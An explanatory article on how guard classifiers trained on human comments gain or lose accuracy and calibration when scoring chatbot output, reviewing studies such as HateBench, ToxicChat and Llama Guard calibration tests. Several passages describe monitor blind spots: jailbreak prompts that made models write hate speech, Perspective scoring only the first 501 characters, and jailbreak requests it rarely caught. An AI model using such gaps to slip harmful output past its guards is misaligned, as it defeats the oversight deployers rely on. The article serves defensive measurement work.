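# Detecting changed error rates when guard classifiers trained on human text are used on machine text

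## Guard classifiers and the meaning of their scores

A guard classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful the text seems. The deployer (whoever runs the guard) picks a threshold, and the guard flags every text that scores at or above it. A news site may hold a flagged comment for a moderator, and a chatbot operator may block a flagged answer before anyone reads it.

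Many guard classifiers learned to recognise harm from comments written by people, and their developers measured the error rates on more comments of the same kind. Deployers now also run these guards on text from language models, which rarely resembles those comments. A guard that wrongly flags one in twenty harmless comments might wrongly flag one in fifty harmless chatbot answers, or one in five. Deployers could measure the new rate directly if they had labels for the answers, but they usually have labels only for the human comments, so they must infer from unlabelled answers whether the error rate has changed.

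### Learning from comments

The best-known guard is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A program sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw trained the first version on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Jigsaw tested it with the New York Times, where moderators were reading about 11,000 comments a day.

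Research on Wikipedia by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation shows most clearly how such labels are made. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 115,737 comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages and asked at least ten crowd-workers per comment whether it contained a personal attack. In a random sample, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments. This left few attacks to train on, so the researchers added comments from around the times when Wikipedia had blocked a user for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were rated as attacks. Attacks were thirteen times as common in the combined set as in the random sample. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means unanimity.

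Later collections were larger. Jigsaw's *Research* lists about 160,000 rated Wikipedia comments and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Jigsaw based three public competitions on these comments, and Unitary's *Detoxify*, a free downloadable classifier, was trained on data from all three. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) used 38 million human-labelled records from the service's live traffic, heavily weighted towards English, for a later Perspective model.

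### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw's engineers designed Perspective with "people talking to each other" in mind, their manager Lucy Vasserman recalls in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Developers of language models later used it in two other ways. Before training a model, they score the training data and remove some or all of the high-scoring text. After training, they test the model's output, usually with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences that researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington selected to provoke toxic completions. The model finishes each half-sentence, and Perspective scores the result. Vasserman names Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as users of this test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and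 found that 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models.

Developers now use guard classifiers on machine text, but the evidence about their errors does not always come from such text. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a hosted guard that can return scores alongside a generated answer. Yet the public test sets in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which gives results as of September 2024, include tweets, Stormfront forum posts, Reddit comments and Jigsaw's toxic comments, all written by people.

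Newer guards reduce the mismatch between the text they were trained on and the text they classify, but they don't eliminate it. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are themselves language models, and they were trained partly on text that other language models wrote. Their deployers still have to handle a shift from older models' text to newer models' text, and they still lack labels for the newer text.

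### Counting mistakes at a threshold

Take a guard that a deployer has checked on 10,000 human comments with known labels. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, so the prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful, is 10%. At the chosen threshold the guard's decisions fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
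| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The guard lets 200 of the 1,000 harmful comments through. Its miss rate is therefore 20%, and its recall, which is one minus the miss rate, is 80%. It flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, here 800 out of 1,250, or 64%. The flag rate is the share of all texts that the guard flags, 12.5%, and it alone needs no labels. The quantities hang together in one equation:

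flag rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

With the figures above, 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. At a threshold of 0.425, Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.34%, far below the 5% in the example, but only 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. Attacks were so rare on Wikipedia that this small share of the harmless comments made up more than a third of the flags. The researchers chose that threshold so that false positives and misses would be equal in number, which made the flag rate equal to the true rate of attacks, but the classifier still missed 37% of the attacks. A flag rate that matches the true rate of attacks therefore doesn't show that the guard makes few mistakes.

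All of these rates except prevalence depend on both the guard and its threshold, and thresholds vary. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective users set theirs between 0.7 and 0.9 (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*). The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, a comment plugin for news sites, rejects comments above 0.8 by default. The choice of threshold can greatly change how many messages are flagged. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) scored tweets sent to one British parliamentary candidate, Ivan Lewis, and found two above 0.8 and ten above 0.7.

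### Ranking and calibration

Makers of guards often report the AUC instead of either error rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. For example, Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 0.977 for their smaller model on English comments. This figure measures how well the model ranks texts and doesn't depend on a threshold.

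Calibration is how well a guard's scores serve as probabilities. The calibration curve gives, for each score, the share of texts with that score that are harmful. A guard is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are harmful, 30% of those scoring 0.3, and so on. The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a guard is from perfect calibration. With texts sorted into bins by score, it is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its harmful share, with each bin weighted by its share of the texts.

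Suppose the 1,250 flagged comments in the example form one bin, with an average score of 0.84 against a harmful share of 0.64, and the 8,750 others form a second, with an average score of 0.05 against a harmful share of 0.023. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.027, and their weighted average is 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.875 × 0.027, or about 0.05. The average is small because 87.5% of the comments are unflagged, but the scores of the flagged comments, which matter more, overstate the harmful share by 20 percentage points.

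Ranking, calibration and error rates can each change while another stays the same. If the deployer squares every score and the threshold, the guard flags the same texts and ranks them in the same order, but its calibration changes, because a text that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.64 and is just as likely to be harmful. Moving only the threshold changes both error rates but not ranking or calibration. A guard that gave every comment in the example a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them are harmful, but it could not rank them, and at any threshold above 0.10 it would miss every harmful one.

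Real guards can also rank text well while their scores are inaccurate as probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues drew 1,000 tweets evenly from across Perspective's range of scores and had five trained annotators label each one. Perspective ranked these tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. But among tweets scoring about 0.7, the estimated chance of toxicity was only 0.2. The researchers then fitted a corrected curve to four-fifths of the tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, roughly the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

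The share of toxic texts in the data used to normalise Perspective's scores may partly explain why a score of 0.7 meant a probability of only 0.2 on election tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report, from Jigsaw's technical documentation, that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. On such a mix, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. If harmful and harmless texts each keep their usual spread of scores but only one text in ten is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of nine, to 7 to 27, and the probability drops to about 0.21. For a score of 0.8, it drops to about 0.31. The match with the 0.2 on election tweets may be partly luck, because the result also depends on the raters, and the five annotators found between 12 and 103 toxic tweets in the same thousand.

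The meaning of the probability is not settled. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the majority verdict and others on the share of raters who saw an attack, so seven votes out of ten became a label of 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. A score from the first kind of model estimates the chance that most raters would see an attack, while a score from the second estimates the share who would. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, used the second meaning, so a score of 0.8 was supposed to mean that eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues tested this with 17,280 participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Where Perspective gave a likelihood of 90%, only half of the participants agreed. A deployer is better off measuring the calibration curve on labelled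 text than taking it from the documentation.

### What the deployer can see

The deployer applies the same guard to a source sample, the 10,000 labelled human comments, and a target sample of unlabelled machine-written texts. The deployer can calculate every quantity introduced so far by counting in the source sample. For the target sample, the deployer has only the scores, which are enough to calculate the flag rate at any threshold.

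*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) frames the problem in terms of the score distribution and the calibration curve, which together determine prevalence, miss rate, false-positive rate and precision. The deployer knows the score distribution for the target sample but not the calibration curve. Without labels, the deployer must assume that something measured on the source sample still holds on the target. The standard assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, lead to different estimates.

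Even an unchanged guard may score the two samples differently for technical reasons. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that is missing from its published documentation, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Many comments fit within that limit, but a long chatbot answer does not, so anything harmful in its later paragraphs has no effect on the score.

### When the guard changes

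All of this assumes that the guard stays fixed. A hosted guard runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can replace the model without telling anyone. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, offered no version numbers that users could pin, and by its own account did not announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts flagged as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or from 22% to 12% of the same texts. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but the counts give 46%.) Someone who had scored human comments in 2020 and a model's answers in 2023 could easily have attributed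 a drop of that size to the model.

Rescoring also changed how models ranked. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for less than six months and then covered 37 language models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its outputs were the same.

The first precaution is to score the source and target samples with the same version of the guard, ideally on the same day, which requires keeping the source texts as well as their old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the guard has changed. Version numbers make this check much easier. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016) shows a classifier for damaging Wikipedia edits that returned its version with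 every score, so users could see why one edit went from 0.29 under version 0.1.1 to 0.18 under 0.1.2. OpenAI's hosted guard is called "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change. Detoxify and other downloadable guards do not change as long as the deployer keeps the same file. Llama Guard takes its definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, so the deployer has to keep the policy unchanged too.

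Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. This preserves a record of how it scored human text, but nobody will be able to add scores for machine text written after the shutdown. A deployer who checked Perspective on labelled comments can keep the comments and labels, but will have to measure the miss rate and false-positive rate again for its replacement.

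## What labelled studies found on machine text

A few research groups have labelled machine-written text and counted guards' mistakes on it. Their counts indicate roughly how large a change a label-free method has to detect. Guards made more mistakes on machine text than on human text in some comparisons and fewer in others. Their results differed at least as much between language models as between human and machine text.

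### Eight guards and six language models

The most detailed of these studies, *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is about hate speech. It sent six language models short requests about 34 identity groups, such as women, Muslims and refugees. Half the requests asked for something toxic, harmful or negative about the group, and the rest for something positive or neutral. Each model received each request on its own and inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to make a model drop its safety rules. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four openly available ones (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT).

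This produced 11,016 texts. Two researchers labelled each one as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.846, far above the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Of the texts, 3,178 were refusals, and 3,641 of the remaining 7,838 were hateful.

The researchers then ran eight guards on these texts: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation guard, two versions of Detoxify and four downloadable hate-speech classifiers. They used Perspective's and Detoxify's scores for attacks on identity, which are closer to hate speech than the general toxicity scores.

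They report most results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example of 10,000 comments, precision is 64% and recall is 80%, so F1 is 0.71. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.96. Shen and colleagues average the two scores, which would give 0.84 here.

| F1 | Human posts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | OPT | Dolly2 | Baichuan2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.621 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
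| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.658 | 0.905 | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.710 | 0.844 | 0.687 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.731 | 0.787 | 0.917 | 0.949 |
| HSBERT | 0.548 | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
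| BERT-HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.613 | 0.773 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.849 | 0.828 |

The guards did better on most models' text than on human posts, although most of the guards had been trained on human posts. But every guard's F1 varied by at least 0.2 across models, and its F1 on human posts was either within that range or at most 0.06 below it. Perspective's F1 was 0.885 on Vicuna's text and 0.621 on GPT-4's, so knowing only that a text was machine-written would not have been enough to predict how well Perspective would do on it.

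All eight guards did worse on GPT-4 text than on GPT-3.5 text, though the difference was very small for TweetHate. Only Perspective did worse on GPT-4 text than on human posts.

### What changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

F1 is a poor measure of a change in error rates because it also depends on prevalence. If the guard in the example keeps its miss rate of 20% and its false-positive rate of 5%, its F1 on the harmful class is 0.86 when half of the comments are harmful but 0.24 when 1% are. Prevalence also differed in this study, where 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful but only 31% of the GPT-4 texts were.

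Shen and colleagues also give Perspective's accuracy on the harmless texts alone, which doesn't depend on prevalence. It fell from 0.815 on GPT-3.5 to 0.463 on GPT-4. These accuracies, the class counts and F1 are enough to work out the other rates.

| Perspective | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 72% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| Miss rate | about 6% | about 2% |
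| Precision | about 93% | about 45% |
| Flag rate | about 72% | about 67% |

Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts, nearly three times the share for GPT-3.5, and missed a slightly smaller share of the hateful texts. Lowering the threshold would have moved both error rates in the same directions. The change in the prevalence of hate explains little of the drop in F1. With its GPT-3.5 error rates, Perspective would have scored about 0.84 on the GPT-4 texts instead of 0.62.

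*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on these derived rates. It scored the same texts again and reports F1 values of 0.933 and 0.613 for Perspective on the two models. The paper's overall precision and recall imply that F1 was computed for the hateful class only. The rates in the table give 0.93 and 0.61 for that class.

The flag rate is the only row a deployer without labels could have seen, and it fell by five percentage points while the false-positive rate nearly tripled. GPT-4 wrote less hate, which reduced the number of correct flags, but its harmless text was wrongly flagged more often, so the two changes almost cancelled out.

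If the false-positive rate in the example rose by the same factor, the guard would flag about 1,300 of the 9,000 harmless comments instead of 450. Its precision would drop from 64% to 38%, even if it caught as many harmful comments as before.

### Swearing in harmless text

Shen and colleagues give two explanations for why the guards had trouble with GPT-4's texts. The first is profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. One such text used several swear words while praising women for being good at multitasking. The human labellers called it harmless, but OpenAI's guard flagged it. The second explanation is that GPT-4's writing had a more diverse vocabulary and was harder to read. Its average reading level was 12.4, against 10.0 for GPT-3.5, on a scale based on word and sentence length.

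Profanity fits the results better than difficult or unusual wording, which could just as well have led guards to miss more hate. Guards that treat swearing as a sign of hate would flag more harmless text and miss little hate, as Perspective did.

But the swearing came partly from the experiment. Both jailbreak prompts told the model to play a character who swears constantly, with more than two swear words in every sentence. GPT-4 may simply have followed this instruction more closely than GPT-3.5 when it wrote something kind. A customer-service chatbot running on GPT-4 gets no such instruction, so its deployer shouldn't expect a false-positive rate of 54%, though the deployer of a role-playing chatbot might. The prompt can affect the false-positive rate as much as the model does, and a guard that has passed a test on a model's polite answers may still fail on the same model's rude ones.

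Results also differed between identity groups, which the average does not show. On human posts, Perspective did better on texts about gay and lesbian people (F1 of 0.804 and 0.836) than on texts about straight people (0.757). On machine text, it did worse on texts about gay and lesbian people (0.667 and 0.675) than on texts about straight people (0.834). A deployer who has checked that a guard performs similarly across groups on human comments would have to check again on machine text.

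### How far the human comparison can be trusted

The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because the same three researchers labelled all the machine text. They agreed most on GPT-4's text (alpha = 0.961), so noisy labels can't explain the false positives on it. Noisy labels could explain some of the poor results on OPT, where alpha was only 0.610.

The human posts are a separate collection of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments labelled by more than 11,000 crowd-workers. If the crowd-workers judged hate speech by a different standard from the three researchers, every guard would appear to do worse on human text even though the guards were the same. The human posts were also more varied. When Shen and colleagues plotted a sample of texts by similarity, the human posts were the most scattered, and GPT-4's texts lay further from them than the other models'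 did.

Becker and colleagues also found lower F1 on human posts. Perspective scored 0.484, which they take as a worse result than the original 0.679. Much of the gap may come from leaving the harmless class out of the average, so it isn't good evidence that Perspective got worse.

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) found a difference in the same direction when the same people labelled both kinds of text. Six trained students labelled social media posts and statements that GPT-3 had written about minority groups. About 40% of the 982 test texts came from GPT-3, and classifier accuracy was 20% higher on these than on the human ones. This design avoids the problem of different labellers, but several of the classifiers had trained on texts from the same mixture, so this kind of machine text was not new to them.

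### Comment classifiers on GPT-3 text

In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the situation that most resembles a deployer's. They trained a classifier only on news-site comments from Civil Comments, then used it on text from GPT-3, with labels from paid annotators.

They made two sets of about 1,000 texts. For the first, GPT-3 continued half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, many of which come from web pages that Reddit users linked to. For the second, it completed a template in which a member of some profession makes a controversial or hateful statement during a heated conversation about politics, sports, religion or relationships.

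| | RealToxicityPrompts | Heated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Log loss | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Log loss penalises a classifier for giving a low probability to the correct label. A classifier that gave every text a probability of 0.5, which conveys no information, would have a loss of 0.69. The trained classifier's loss was slightly lower than this on the first set and much higher on the second, because there it was often confident and wrong.

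Perspective also performed poorly on the same texts. Its Cohen's kappa with the annotators was 0.36 on the first set and 0.15 on the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table compares two kinds of machine text, not machine text with comments. The difference between them cannot be attributed to the prompts alone, because the model changed too. Zheng and colleagues used an older version of GPT-3 for the first set because the newer one wrote little toxic text when given those half-sentences. Within the second set, the model stayed the same, but the classifier's loss still varied considerably between templates that differed by only a few words.

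The same researchers built an artificial case to show how a classifier can go wrong like this. People who post angry comments may also make more grammatical mistakes, and a classifier can learn to use the mistakes as a sign of toxicity. A language model writes grammatically whatever the content. To exaggerate this effect, they had GPT-3 add mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless comments in the test data. The resulting classifier labelled only 6% of the test texts correctly. Real shifts are unlikely to be that severe, but relying on a clue that is less useful in the new text is enough to change a guard's error rates.

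Zheng and colleagues also tried several training methods meant to make classifiers ignore such clues. None gave a significant improvement when they chose the settings using comments alone. When they used labelled GPT-3 texts instead, the best method reduced the calibration error on the heated conversations from 0.32 to 0.21.

### A new setting with human authors

When a guard is moved from comments to chatbot answers, a machine writes the text instead of a person, and the text comes from a conversation with an assistant instead of a public argument. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the second change alone, using 10,166 messages that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. The researchers labelled about 7% of the messages toxic.

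| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

Perspective and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, are guards that were both built for online comments. Perspective missed 97% of the toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but its flags were correct about as often as random flags would have been.

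To see how much of this was due to the training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on different collections and tested each version on the chatbot messages. The version trained on Jigsaw's comments caught 19% of the toxic messages with a precision of 57%, while the version trained on other messages from the same demo caught 69% with a precision of 76%. People wrote all of these texts, so machine authorship did not cause the loss of 50 percentage points in recall.

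Some of the loss arises because the researchers and Perspective's developers defined harm differently. The researchers counted a chatbot user's message as toxic if it politely asked for something vile or hid such a request in a jailbreak prompt. Perspective caught only 1.2% of the jailbreak messages. Its developers built it to find remarks that drive people out of a discussion, and a polite request for a racist story may not do that.

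The threshold explains much of the remaining loss in recall. To save labelling work, the researchers had set aside messages that Perspective scored below about 0.04, roughly 60% of the first batch. In a trial sample, only one of 48 toxic messages scored that low. Perspective therefore scored nearly all toxic messages higher than most harmless ones, but almost no toxic messages reached 0.7, the threshold its documentation recommended. Its ranking was still useful in the new setting, and a deployer who found the same pattern in a target sample could recover much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold.

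### Calibration from one model to the next

Most of the guards discussed so far were comment classifiers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards that are language models, including three versions of Llama Guard, on 12 labelled datasets. They measured the expected calibration error of each guard's confidence in its own verdict, whether that verdict was harmful or harmless.

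On chatbot responses, a guard called MD-Judge had the lowest average error, at 11.4%. The other eight ranged from 17.8% to 28%. Most of the guards were overconfident. They gave more than half of their verdicts a confidence above 90% but were right less often than that.

The researchers also give both error rates for the Llama Guard family. These are the figures for Llama Guard 3 on the four sets of responses:

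| Test set | Who wrote the responses | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca models | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| WildGuardMix | Several models | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| HarmBench | Several models | 35.3% | 3.7% |

The guard's two error rates nearly swap between the last two rows. On WildGuardMix it missed more than a third of the harmful responses and rarely flagged a harmless one, and on HarmBench it did the reverse. Language models wrote the responses in both sets. But the sets cover different categories of harm, with HarmBench including copyright violations, so some of the change may come from the labels. The same reservation applies to the first two rows, which share their prompts and come from closely related models.

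A narrower test by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They divided one dataset of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one set of labels, by the model that wrote each response. The first Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on Llama 2's responses and 49.4% on Solar's. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's.

No model was hard for every guard. The first Llama Guard had its worst result on Solar's responses, but WildGuard did better on them than on those of seven other models. Calibration therefore depends on the combination of guard and generator, so one guard's published result on a model's text is little help in predicting how another guard will do on it.

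These groups were small, with 33 to 69 responses each. A percentage measured on Solar's 45 responses has a standard error of up to seven points, so a difference of five or ten points between two models could easily be due to chance. The largest gaps, of 28 and 39 points, are unlikely to be. The jailbreaks probably also worked more often on some models than on others, which affects calibration error because these guards make different kinds of mistakes on harmful and harmless text.

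Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on a single model's responses, as the early Llama Guards were, do worse on unfamiliar models because of that training. This is plausible, but it can't be the only cause, since WildGuard's developers used responses from many models and its calibration error still varied fourfold.

The researchers also tried to correct the calibration. One method, temperature scaling, uses labelled data to find a single number that makes all of a guard's probabilities more or less extreme. Llama Guard 3's calibration error on WildGuardMix responses was 11.1% before scaling. It rose to 13.0% when they fitted the number on an unrelated set of prompts, and fell to 8.6% when they used 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix.

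A second method, batch calibration, needs no labels. It adjusts the guard's probabilities using their average over a batch of target texts. This can make calibration much worse when the batch contains an unusual share of harmful texts. On a test set of entirely harmful prompts, the method raised WildGuard's calibration error from 4.4% to 25.2%. The average score was high because all the prompts were harmful, but the method adjusted for it as if it were bias in the guard.

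### Newer guards and newer models

Guards have improved since then. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard has an expected calibration error of 8.5% (95% interval 6.8% to 10.6%) and an AUC of 0.95 on WildGuardMix. However, WildGuardMix dates from 2024, so the text is older than the guard.

Surface clues still mislead newer guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on chatbots. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged more of these prompts as the number of such words increased. Swearing has a similar effect on Perspective.

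Evidence on newer generators is harder to get because they refuse to write hateful text. Becker and colleagues repeated the whole HateBench procedure with nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, both from August 2025. Each model received 1,836 prompts. GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 and gpt-oss-20b refused 1,520, and neither wrote any hateful texts. The current version of GPT-4 also wrote none, because both jailbreak prompts had stopped working on it. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 1,253 hateful texts.

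The researchers took these labels from another language model, GPT-5-mini, and checked them against human labels on 900 texts. The two agreed on 88%, and when they disagreed about whether a text was hateful, GPT-5-mini was usually the one that labelled it hateful. They agreed on all 200 checked texts from the two newer OpenAI models, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the standard prompts no longer make those models produce hate speech.

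Measuring a guard's miss rate requires hateful texts. Becker and colleagues conclude that guards still do worse on GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5, but their GPT-5 data can only support a claim about false positives. Liu and colleagues had the same problem earlier. All nine of their guards had a calibration error of zero on GPT-4's responses to jailbreak prompts, because the responses were clear refusals, which are easy to classify. A guard with a perfect score on such a sample can still miss harmful responses.

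A deployer who replaces one chatbot model with another should therefore treat the new model's answers as a new target sample, even if the guard, threshold and users stay the same. Error rates measured on the old model's answers may predict the guard's error rates on the new model's answers no better than error rates measured on human comments do.

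## How filtering a model's output changes the guard's errors

Machine text often reaches the deployer's guard after another classifier has shaped or filtered it. The model's developer may have removed high-scoring documents from the training data, trained the model against a classifier's score, or blocked some of its answers. The comments in a source sample have usually gone through none of these steps.

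The other classifier is often closely related to the guard. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. Google used Perspective while training Gemini, and the makers of OLMo filtered its training data with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. The reports for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, described no filter for harmful training data, so a deployer often can't find out what the developer used.

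### The chance of harm after a filter

Take all the texts to which the guard gives some score s. The height of the calibration curve at s is the chance that one of them is harmful. Now suppose each text survives a filter with probability a, which can differ from text to text. Among the survivors with score s, Bayes' rule gives:

new chance of harm at s = old chance × E[a given s and harmful] / E[a given s]

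E stands for an average. The numerator is the average survival probability of the harmful texts with that score, and the denominator is the same average over all texts with that score. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) covers any number of classes.

If the filter uses only the guard's own score, all texts with score s have the same chance of surviving, so the calibration curve doesn't change at any score where some text survives.

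Filtering does change the error rates. In the example of 10,000 comments, the guard flags 800 harmful and 450 harmless comments and misses 200 harmful ones. Suppose a filter running the same guard removes half of the flagged comments at random. Precision is still 64%, because 400 of the remaining 625 flagged comments are harmful. But the 200 missed comments are now a third of the 600 harmful ones, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 33%. If the filter removed every flagged comment, the miss rate on the rest would be 100%. The filter changes both class-conditional score distributions (the spread of scores among harmful texts and among harmless texts).

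A filter that uses a different classifier can also change the guard's calibration curve. Suppose 75% of the texts the guard scores above 0.75 are harmful, and the filter removes 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such texts, 75 of the 750 harmful ones and 175 of the 250 harmless ones remain, so precision above 0.75 falls from 75% to 30%.

Precision can fall without the guard flagging harmless text more often. The last two columns below apply the same removal rates to the 10,000 comments in the example, first to the flagged comments only and then to all of them.

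| | No filter | Same guard removes half of flagged | Second classifier, flagged only | Second classifier, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments left | 1,000 | 600 | 280 | 100 |
| Harmless comments left | 9,000 | 8,775 | 8,865 | 6,300 |
| Precision | 64% | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 6.2% |

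Both error rates are unchanged in the last column because the filter removed the same share of harmful comments at every guard score, which produces label shift. A real filter probably falls between the last two columns, since texts that score high on one classifier tend to score high on another.

*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about systems that select candidates in several stages. Selecting on the score alone adds no error at a given score, though it can shift the average within a wide bin. For example, a filter that removed only texts scoring above 0.9 would lower the harmful share among the remaining texts scoring above 0.75. When the selection uses information beyond the score, even a perfectly calibrated score can become miscalibrated for the candidates that remain, and only a correction fitted to those candidates can fix it.

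Simulations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) showed that a perfectly calibrated model appeared to overstate patients' risk when selection favoured those without the condition. A filter that favours harmless text likewise makes a calibrated guard appear to overstate the risk that text is harmful.

### Detoxified models in 2021

DeepMind researchers measured this kind of change on text from a language model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried to make its output less toxic in three ways:

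- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest setting kept only 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** A separate classifier, trained on Civil Comments, scored up to four continuations of each prompt. The system returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote, using a small classifier trained on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions.

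The three methods worked very well as measured by Perspective's scores. Given a non-toxic prompt and 25 attempts, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. Using all three methods and the strictest data filter reduced that chance to 1%.

The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The average human toxicity rating also fell, so the methods did reduce toxic output. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. One false positive, an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, scored 0.95.

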